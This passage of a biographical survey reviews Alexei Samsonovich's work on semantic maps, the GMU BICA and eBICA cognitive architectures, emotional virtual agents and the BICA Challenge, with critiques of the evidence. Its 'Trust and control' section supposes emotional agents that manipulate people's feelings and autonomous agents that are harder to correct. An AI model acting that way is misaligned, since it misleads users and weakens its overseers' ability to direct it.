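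When the words stop moving, the program rotates the map so that its first axis follows the direction of greatest spread, the second follows the greatest remaining spread, and so on. These axes are the principal components. Samsonovich and Ascoli named them by looking at the words at each end:

- good versus bad (valence)
- exciting versus calming (arousal)
- open versus closed (freedom)
- copious versus essential (richness)

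The first three axes account for 95% of the variance in the words' positions on the finished map, and the first four account for more than 99.9%. These percentages do not measure how much of the words' meaning the map captures. On the first axis, after rescaling, "good" is at 2.13, "fine" at 1.70, "okay" at 1.36 and "sad" at −1.89.

### How well the map holds up

To check the axes, Samsonovich and Ascoli built maps from other thesauri and from WordNet, an English word database developed at Princeton University. They also used ANEW, a list of about a thousand English words that people had rated for pleasure, arousal and dominance. The table gives the correlation of each axis with its counterpart, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

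| Compared with | Shared words | Valence | Arousal | Freedom | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 5,926 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| French thesaurus | 4,704 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| German thesaurus | 5,290 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Spanish thesaurus | 1,269 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| ANEW ratings | 451 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.09 | none |

Valence is the only axis with strong support throughout, but much of its agreement with WordNet and ANEW comes from separating good words from bad ones. The correlation falls to between 0.36 and 0.46 among good words alone or bad words alone, so the map is less reliable for ranking words within either group.

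Samsonovich and Ascoli also found that the map classified 99% of the thesaurus's synonym and antonym pairs correctly, but this is a weak test because the program had built the map from those same pairs. In a more informative test, they placed 1,000 colours on a sphere, treated close neighbours as synonyms and nearly opposite points as antonyms, and gave the program only a small sample of these links. It reconstructed the sphere with three significant dimensions, so the method does not always produce four.

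The map leaves out most of what distinguishes one subject from another. Unrelated words outnumber synonyms by about 1,500 to one, and many of them lie close together by chance, so neighbouring words are likely to be similar only if they are already known to be related. "Emigrant" lies nearest the centre because it has little to do with the map's four contrasts, not because it has almost no meaning. A word with several senses, such as "mean", has a single position that is a compromise between them. Samsonovich and Ascoli estimate the error in a typical word's coordinates at roughly 10–20%.

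They identified another gap in 2013. The words "abstract" and "specific" are antonyms, but both are about equally abstract. Most antonyms are like this, so a map built from them cannot place general words at one end and specific words at the other. Samsonovich and Ascoli therefore used a different relation from WordNet, which records that a vertebrate is a kind of animal, for example. For 124,408 words, they looked for the values of x that minimise

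Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ − 1)² + μ Σ xᵢ²

The first sum runs over all pairs in which word i is the more general term, and it is smallest when each general term lies one unit above the specific one. The second sum, weighted by μ, keeps the values from growing too large. Simply counting levels would have failed because WordNet's hierarchy contains loops.

"Entity" ranked highest and "Velociraptor" lowest. The new dimension was almost unrelated to the old ones, accounting for at most 2% of the variance in valence. It also helped separate 13 kinds of text, including Shakespeare's sonnets, film reviews and a speech by Barack Obama, nearly as well as valence did. But "mammal" and "vertebrate" also ranked near the top, probably because WordNet has many levels of animals below them. The scale seems to measure a word's place in WordNet's hierarchy more than abstractness in the ordinary sense, and Samsonovich and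 Ascoli called the label tentative.

The names of the original axes are also open to dispute. The axes resemble the dimensions that the psychologist Charles Osgood found in the 1950s by asking people to rate words on scales such as "warm" to "cold", and Samsonovich and Ascoli took this resemblance as support. *Ousiometrics* (2026) reports from a large-scale analysis that Osgood's framework "does not fully hold up", and proposes power, danger and structure instead. The new analysis supports the general idea that a few dimensions underlie much of meaning, but it weakens the case for treating valence, arousal and freedom as the natural axes, since other axes can describe the same space.

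### GMU BICA and the DARPA programme

While developing the map, Samsonovich and Ascoli also worked with De Jong on a cognitive architecture for DARPA's BICA programme, which began in 2005. According to the blog Conscious Entities (2007), the programme aimed to create artificial cognition with human flexibility and power, ultimately for military use. Teams would design architectures in the first phase and build them in the second.

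Rutgers University's *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* lists George Mason among the participants in the design phase, along with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon and others. The Air Force Research Laboratory published the George Mason team's final report, *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (2008), which covers September 2005 to August 2007.

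DARPA cancelled the second phase, reportedly because it was too ambitious. The date of the cancellation is uncertain. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) described the phase as "now under way" in August 2007, but DARPA was still seeking proposals then, so that description does not show that any team had started building.

The architecture, GMU BICA, represents knowledge as schemas. A schema is a general template for an object, event, rule or action, such as yielding to a car on the right. To use one, the system copies it, links the copy to the current situation and checks whether its conditions hold.

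The more unusual element is the mental state, a group of these copies that share the perspective of one person at a particular time and place. "I-Now" contains what the agent currently perceives and thinks, "I-Past" what it experienced earlier and "I-Next" what it expects. The agent can also represent other people's mental states this way, such as "Boss-Now". George Mason University's *BICA Project* defines the self as an "imaginary abstraction", so the "I" in these labels does not refer to the program or its body. The system represents the self through a set of basic beliefs that an agent holds about itself.

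The final report illustrates this with a scene in which the agent has driven its boss around a virtual city. The boss gets out, tells the agent to go home and fill the tank, and mentions taking a train. The agent hears this in I-Now and creates Boss-Now to hold the boss's wishes and plans. It also simulates Boss-Next, in which the boss has to get to the station.

The agent then imagines driving home, filling the tank and offering the boss a ride, though nobody has asked for one. The imagined refuelling has no location at first, but the conceptual map links a tank to a petrol pump and a pump to a petrol station. The city has only one station, so the agent knows where to go. It arranges the imagined states into a plan and offers the ride. When it speaks, the perspectives shift. I-Now becomes I-Previous, the old I-Previous becomes I-Past and moves to long-term storage, and part of I-Next becomes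 the new I-Now. The boss prefers to walk, so the agent drops the offer.

This scene explains the design rather than recording a test. The team did write a prototype, and the table compares the eight planned components with those listed for the prototype.

| Component | Function | Listed in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holds the current mental states | Yes |
| Semantic memory | Stores schemas | Yes |
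| Episodic memory | Stores past mental states | Yes |
| Input-output buffer | Connects the agent to its surroundings | Yes |
| Cognitive maps | Index schemas and memories by meaning | Yes |
| Driving engine | Applies the rules that run the system | Yes |
| Procedural memory | Holds built-in functions such as arithmetic | No |
| Reward and punishment | Supplies basic values such as pain and pleasure | No |

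The list of working mental states includes only I-Now, I-Next and I-Past, while the scene with the boss requires several more. An early version could recognise the faces of a cube in a line drawing and reproduced the Necker cube effect, in which such a drawing seems to flip between two orientations. The team gave DARPA films of the prototype running, but its report contains no scores.

The team had planned demanding tests for the architecture. *Integrated hybrid cognitive architecture for a virtual roboscout*, by Samsonovich, Ascoli and colleagues, presented it as the mind of a simulated robot scout. The final report describes tasks that would suit such a scout. In one, a surveillance agent remembers a suspect driving away from the scene ten minutes before a crime. It must then recall an earlier traffic jam and work out that the suspect may have been taking a detour towards the scene.

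Another task tests self-awareness. A player tries to reach one of two exits before a guard who moves behind a glass wall. In some rounds the guard is the player's reflection, which copies every move but cannot stop the player at the exit. The player has to discover the difference from behaviour alone. Most undergraduates managed it in 10 to 20 trials. The team gave no result for GMU BICA and had only analysed such tasks "to make sure that we can handle them".

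The evidence therefore suggests that the team produced a detailed design and a partial prototype, but it does not support the claim in George Mason University's report that the result was "a robust cognitive system capable of significant cognitive growth". All of this evidence comes from the team. dblp lists several comparisons of cognitive architectures from the following years, but Samsonovich wrote or co-wrote them, so they are not independent assessments either.

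### Tutoring, NeuroNavigator and consciousness

The main application of the architecture was a tutoring system, the Cognitive Constructor, which Samsonovich and De Jong developed with Anastasia Kitsantas, an educational psychologist at George Mason. Kitsantas studies self-regulated learning, in which students set goals, monitor their progress and change their approach when it fails. GMU BICA was a good starting point because a tutor that can represent a student's goals and beliefs could in principle detect when the student has misjudged a problem.

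dblp lists two papers on the system from 2008. The later titles suggest a change of emphasis, from building a tutor to assessing its critical components in 2010, detecting students' awareness of their own thinking in 2011, and studying how people prepare to solve problems in 2015. There is no measured result to show that students learned more with the Cognitive Constructor than without it. Samsonovich returned to virtual tutors in Moscow with a different architecture.

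He and Ascoli also returned to the hippocampus with NeuroNavigator. In papers in 2010 and 2011, they presented it first as a "universal cognitive microcircuit" and then as an architecture for networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do. It was an attempt to connect the high-level designs of these years with neurons, and it appears to continue their 2005 pathfinding model.

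Several papers from 2007 and 2008, one co-authored by the biophysicist Harold Morowitz, concern consciousness. Their aim was to measure the content of conscious states, such as how pleasant or exciting an experience is, using the semantic map as the scale. In *The Mind-Brain Relationship as a Mathematical Problem*, Ascoli (2013) makes the case by analogy with heat. Temperature seemed unrelated to mechanics until physicists showed that it reflects the motion of molecules, and a mathematics of experience might likewise turn out to match one of brain activity. One objection is that the map measures words, which a machine without experience could also produce. Even a perfect match between reports and brain activity would leave open what Ascoli calls the ultimate "hard problem" of why any physical thing should feel like anything.

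## Emotional agents at MEPhI and his views on human-level AI

In Moscow, Samsonovich has worked mainly on artificial agents that respond to people emotionally. He builds them on eBICA, an "emotional biologically inspired cognitive architecture" that he introduced in 2013, two years before he moved there. eBICA combines the semantic map with the mental states of GMU BICA and adds emotional evaluations.

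ACT-R and Soar, another well-known architecture, are each one large program. By contrast, *Social–Emotional Conversational Agents Based on Cognitive Architectures and Machine Learning* (Dolgikh, Samsonovich and Tikhomirova, 2024) describes eBICA as a theoretical framework with dozens of specialised implementations. This structure makes eBICA easy to adapt but hard to test, because a failed experiment may be evidence against one implementation but not against the theory.

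### How an eBICA agent chooses an action

In eBICA, every actor and every action has an appraisal, which is an emotional evaluation in the form of a position on a semantic map. The usual axes are valence, arousal and dominance. When one actor does something to another, both actors' appraisals change. Dolgikh and colleagues give the rule as

X := (1 − rw)X + rw·a

Y := (1 − rw)Y + rw·a⁺

Here X is the appraisal of the actor who performs the action, and Y is the appraisal of the one who receives it. The expected effects on the two are a and a⁺, and w is the action's significance. The constant r sets how quickly appraisals change. Each event therefore moves an appraisal part of the way towards a new position, and older events gradually lose influence.

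*An Approach to Building Emotional Intelligence in Artifacts* (Samsonovich, 2012), published a year before eBICA, applies the rule in a simulation that uses only valence and dominance and gives every action the same significance. An action's effect on the receiver mirrors its effect on the performer, with dominance reversed, so an agent that yields loses dominance and the other agent gains it.

The simulation also has a rule for choosing actions. The likelihood of an action is proportional to

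a · X + a · Y′

where Y′ is the receiver's appraisal with dominance reversed, and negative totals count as zero. The dot means multiplying the two valences, multiplying the two dominances and adding the results. An agent is therefore likely to choose actions that fit its own standing and the mirror image of the other agent's.

Suppose two agents, Ann and Ben, both have a valence of 0.3, but Ann's dominance is 0.2 and Ben's is −0.2. For Ann, X and Y′ add up to a valence of 0.6 and a dominance of 0.4. Hitting Ben scores 0.58 (0.26 × 0.6 + 1.07 × 0.4), greeting him scores 0.62, and the other two actions have negative scores. The table gives the positions Samsonovich took from his word map and the resulting chances for each agent.

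| Action | Valence | Dominance | Ann's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0.26 | 1.07 | 49% | 0% |
| Yield | 0.43 | −1.03 | 0% | 57% |
| Greet | 0.93 | 0.15 | 51% | 43% |
| Withdraw | −1.66 | −0.42 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose Ann hits Ben. Samsonovich set r to 0.01, but this example uses 0.1 to make the change easier to see. Ann's dominance rises to 0.29 and Ben's falls to −0.29, which raises Ben's chance of yielding on his turn to 65%. If he yields, their dominance moves to 0.36 and −0.36. Ann's chance of hitting him next time then rises to 58%, so a small initial difference has started to grow into a stable hierarchy.

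The example also exposes a weakness. The word "hit" has a slightly positive valence on the map, perhaps because it can also mean a success, so the blow barely changes either agent's valence. In the simulation, all agents ended up with positive valence no matter how often they hit one another.

The agents started with tiny random differences, and stable patterns formed after about 100 steps. Two agents became mirror images, one dominant and one submissive. A third agent took a position halfway between them. With four or more agents, no lasting ranks formed, and the agents kept drifting up and down and trading places.

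### What a moral schema adds

Ann and Ben have no standard for how they should treat each other. A moral schema provides one by defining the normal relationship between actors and pushing their behaviour towards it. Dolgikh and colleagues call an actor's appraisal under normal conditions a "feeling". To keep a relationship normal, an agent should choose actions whose appraisals are close to these feelings and evenly distributed around them.

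If Ann and Ben are normally equals on good terms, their feelings might both have a valence of 0.6 and a dominance of 0. Of the four actions, greeting is closest to this position. After Ann's blow, the schema would therefore favour a greeting from Ben, which would reduce the gap by moving their dominance to 0.24 and −0.24. But repeated actions pull an appraisal towards their average position, so endless greetings would eventually carry Ben past the normal state. The chosen actions must therefore balance around that state. The feelings themselves change only in a serious conflict that no acceptable action can resolve.

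*Modeling Social Emotions in Intelligent Agents Based on the Mental State Formalism* (Samsonovich, 2012) uses such schemas to explain emotions that involve more than one point of view. In one example, two agents trust each other in a relationship that allows only one partner. If one of them turns to a third agent, the schema that represented trust produces guilt in the one who leaves and jealousy in the one left behind, without the program having to analyse the whole situation again.

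Another schema covers shame and pride. An agent uses up a resource for pleasure and suffers later when none is left. It remembers the cause, feels shame and consumes less next time, which turns the shame into pride. Samsonovich acknowledged that an agent with a specified goal could also find this strategy through ordinary planning. He thought the emotional method had an advantage when nobody had set a goal in advance. These worked illustrations show how the schemas could operate, but not that people's emotions work this way.

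In 2020 Samsonovich extended eBICA to include moods, emotional biases and somatic markers, which represent bodily states. According to *Самсонович, Алексей Владимир*, the page on his publications in MEPhI's repository, the newer model combines an agent's plans and commitments with its moral values and physical comfort.

### Tests with human players

Samsonovich proposed a test of emotional behaviour at the 2016 BICA conference. *Researcher proposes social emotions test for artificial intelligence* (2016), a news release from the university, describes a simple computer game in which a person and a program control characters. A character can strike another, push it aside, greet it, make way for it or help it out of a trap. A successful program would make players want to rescue it before rescuing a human player. Its behaviour should eventually also become statistically identical to a person's.

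These two standards are hard to meet together, since players would have little reason to favour a program that behaved exactly like the other people in the game. The release describes a proposal and gives no results. It also announces a plan to create, within 18 months, a "Virtual Actor" that could set goals and form lasting relationships with people.

Tikhomirova, Chubarov and Samsonovich (2020) tested similar ideas with the game Teleport in *Empirical and modeling study of emotional state dynamics in social videogame paradigms*. Each of 46 MEPhI students aged 22 to 24 played with two virtual actors that ran on eBICA. All three characters start on a platform and try to reach a tower by teleporter, but each needs another player to switch their teleporter on. A player who reaches the tower can save one of the others or escape alone. Players therefore have a reason to form partnerships and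 an opportunity to betray their partners.

During the ten-minute sessions, the researchers recorded electrical activity in two facial muscles, one active in smiling and the other in frowning, and used software to recognise emotions from the players' faces. The eBICA predictions correlated positively with both measurements, and the emotional effects of partnership and betrayal were consistent with the model. The players' reactions built up gradually, possibly because they were adding up their appraisals of several events.

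Tikhomirova and colleagues concluded that the results "confirm the eBICA model", but this is too strong. They compared the model's predictions with players' facial reactions. A much simpler rule, such as that people feel good when helped and bad when betrayed, might have predicted the same reactions. Activity in the two muscles also mainly distinguishes pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones, so it provides little evidence about dominance.

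The human players also behaved differently from the virtual actors. People often kicked other characters, while the actors did not, because kicking almost never helps a player win. In 2020, Samsonovich described this as a problem with the earlier version of eBICA. It suggests that the actors were too rational to pass as human, at least in this respect.

In a later experiment, Dolgikh and colleagues had 16 MEPhI students check into a hotel in virtual reality, once with a receptionist controlled by a program and once with a person in another room typing the receptionist's lines. The students heard both through synthesized speech. They rated the receptionist on attractiveness, social acceptability, trust, individuality and the ability to evoke emotion.

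The students rated the program higher than the person for individuality, and their ratings of its ability to evoke emotion rose after they had talked to it. On several other scales, the researchers found no significant difference, which they took as a sign that the program was human-like. With only 16 students, however, they could easily have missed a real difference. The typing and synthetic voice probably also hid much of what makes a person seem individual.

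The experiment also did not isolate eBICA's contribution. The architecture had generated 10,000 practice dialogues from a prewritten script, choosing among alternative lines that people had rated for emotional tone. A small neural network then learned from these dialogues and produced the hotel replies. A receptionist trained on the same script without eBICA would have been a more informative comparison than a hidden person.

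### Grants and current projects

The Russian Science Foundation has supported this research with three grants. Their dates and titles come from the MEPhI staff profile, and the last column gives one project that each grant funded.

| Period | Title | Example of funded work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 to December 2017 | Investigation of biologically inspired models of cognitive systems | A limited Turing test of virtual actors' social and emotional behaviour |
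| April 2018 to December 2020 | Intellectual agents based on a cognitive model of human-like mind | The Teleport study |
| May 2022 to December 2024 | Socially-emotional artificial intelligence based on biologically inspired cognitive architectures and deep learning | The virtual receptionist |

Only the third title mentions deep learning, which reflects a change of method. From November 2016 to July 2017, he returned to the subject of his doctorate, attractor networks in the brain, with a smaller grant from University College London. The profile lists no grant that began after 2022.

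Some of Samsonovich's recent work concerns what speakers intend. The receptionist used a neural network, trained on 231 examples, to sort a guest's remarks into five categories, such as greeting or booking a room. Conversation on an open subject needs a much wider range. dblp lists a 2025 paper by Tuan Minh Nguyen and Samsonovich on a general-purpose system for detecting intentions in dialogue with neural networks. In another paper from that year, Samsonovich placed intentions in a semantic space, as he had done with words and emotions. If a program could do this reliably, eBICA could appraise remarks that nobody had rated beforehand.

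Stones, the subject of two 2026 papers, is a game for studying cooperation between people and different kinds of agents. Players move among stones, which are the points of a network. In one version, a stone disappears if exactly two players are on it after a move, and the group tries to remove all but two stones in as few moves as possible. A third player would keep the stone from disappearing, so each player has to anticipate the others' moves. People can play through the messaging app Telegram alongside random agents, rule-based agents, neural networks and agents with a biologically inspired architecture. Because they all face the same task and success is easy to measure, Stones could provide the direct comparison with other methods that the earlier experiments lacked.

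Samsonovich has also returned to the work on tutoring systems that he began with De Jong and Kitsantas. *A Virtual Tutor Based on Integration of LLM with a Cognitive Architecture* (Dolgikh, Khabarov and Samsonovich, 2026) describes a tutor in which the language model is meant to handle conversation while eBICA helps the tutor understand and motivate the student. Like the earlier system, the tutor is also meant to help students regulate their own learning. Related papers from 2026 cover essay writing and a pilot study in programming. To find out whether the architecture helps, researchers would need to compare students who use the complete tutor with students who use the same language model alone.

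### The BICA Challenge

These projects are part of a much larger goal, which Samsonovich calls the BICA Challenge. The BICA Society defines it in the 2026 call for papers as "the computational replication of all essential aspects of the human mind". Under this definition, an AI system that outperformed people at many tasks would still fall short if, for example, it lacked a human-like memory of its own past.

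The original plan, from 2008, was to find a "critical mass" of abilities, enough for a machine to go on learning with human help, as a child does. Programmers would then not have to build every ability by hand. Researchers would also design a curriculum for the machine. A sign of progress would be that each new human-level ability took less effort to add. The plan relied on biology because the human brain was the only known system that could learn in this way.

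Samsonovich co-wrote a 2011 paper on the roadmap with Chella, Lebiere and David Noelle, and published a one-page piece that year on measuring the critical mass. The 2026 call still lists both subjects, which suggests that the society has not settled what the critical mass consists of. Without an agreed measure, it is hard to judge how close anyone is to reaching it.

He also co-wrote *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2012 article in *AI Magazine*, with 11 others, including Ben Goertzel, a prominent advocate of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the AI researchers Joscha Bach and John Sowa. The article drew on developmental psychology to outline a roadmap to human-level AGI and proposed seven scenarios as milestones. Because it had so many authors from competing schools, it is better evidence of what they could agree on than of Samsonovich's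 own position.

Writing alone, Samsonovich was more optimistic, and in *Extending Cognitive Architectures* (2013) he expected this approach to produce general-purpose "computational equivalents of the human mind" in the near future. He thought existing architectures first needed additions such as emotional intelligence, human-like episodic memory, imagination and self-awareness. General-purpose AI systems are now in wide use, but they came mainly from language models rather than the architectures he had in mind.

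*Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents*, a survey by Clay, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), summarises three remaining obstacles he named in 2020: machines lacked emotional intelligence, an understanding of context and the ability to learn actively as people do. He has given most attention to the first. According to *Wanted*, Emerj's summary of an interview with him, he thinks people will not come close to seeing machines as conscious until the machines have emotional intelligence.

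One of his arguments for this priority draws on a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers saw emotional relationships among simple shapes moving around a square. Samsonovich concluded that machines need human-level emotional competence, but not a realistic body or voice, for people to accept them emotionally. The experiment supports his claim about bodies and voices better than his claim about competence, because the shapes had no emotional competence of their own. People may therefore accept a machine as emotional even when it has very little emotional competence.

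He has continued to make strong claims for eBICA. In *A proposal for modeling cognitive ontogeny based on the brain-inspired generic framework* (2021), Samsonovich and Eidlin argued that their approach could explain puzzles of human mental development and provide a basis for "strong" AI. The following year, he wrote *Key Advanced Research Initiative: A Manifesto for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* with Sergey Shumsky, Valery Karpov, Artemy Kotov and Anton Kolonin. Kotov's laboratory at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow developed the expressive robot that Samsonovich's group has used in its experiments. The manifesto appeared in the proceedings of the BICA conference, so its first readers already shared much of this outlook.

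### Trust and control

Samsonovich says little about AI safety. No title in his dblp entry concerns the subject, although the BICA Society's 2026 call invites papers on "ethical, trustworthy, explainable AI". He writes about trust, mostly as something a machine needs in order to work with people. In the 2016 news release, he argued that agents should be human-like so that people "could trust them and cooperate with them as with their equals". He made a similar case in 2019 for collaborative robots, which must maintain mutual trust with their users.

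People can trust a machine that does not deserve it. A program that makes players want to rescue it ahead of a person has influence over them, whatever its purpose. Popular Science's *The AI Bots Are About To Get Emotional*, a report on the 2016 test, raised this possibility, describing machines that could learn to "mimic and manipulate human feelings". The test rewards a program for winning people's sympathy but does not check whether it uses that sympathy honestly.

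Samsonovich proposed in 2012 that an agent's goals should come from its own emotions "rather than from externally given instructions", and the 2016 release includes autonomous goal setting among the abilities machines need. Such an agent might cope better with situations its designers did not foresee. It could also be harder to direct or correct, because an instruction would be only one influence on its goals. Moral schemas might restrain it, but they keep relationships close to whatever the agent treats as normal, and it could treat its own dominance as normal.

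### The challenge from language models

The success of language models is the main objection to his programme. These models learned to converse, reason and write software from large amounts of text, without their designers having to build in moral schemas or a model of the self. Clay and colleagues noted in 2023 that GPT-4 already matched human performance on tests such as the bar exam, and later models have gone much further. If broad abilities can emerge from training, a hand-designed copy of the mind's components may be unnecessary, at least for building useful AI.

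The objection is weaker against the BICA Challenge as a scientific goal, because a language model can give a sympathetic answer without revealing how human sympathy works. Developers also often give language models external memories and programs that control their actions, so some parts of a cognitive architecture have returned in a new form.

Samsonovich has responded by combining language models with eBICA. Dolgikh and colleagues argue that language models can recognise the subject and emotional tone of a remark but "do not understand the logic of emotions", even though their responses are often adequate. eBICA can calculate how a relationship should develop, but needs help from a language model to interpret what people say and to put its replies into words.

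This division of labour is plausible, but the receptionist experiment does not show that a strong language model needs eBICA. The experiment's main dialogue network had only about 5.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers learned in training), far fewer than a leading language model, and a separate pretrained model handled other subjects. A leading model may already predict people's emotional reactions as well as eBICA does, because it has learned from many descriptions of them. eBICA could still be useful if it kept an agent's attitudes consistent over a long relationship, or let people inspect the reasons for the agent's behaviour.
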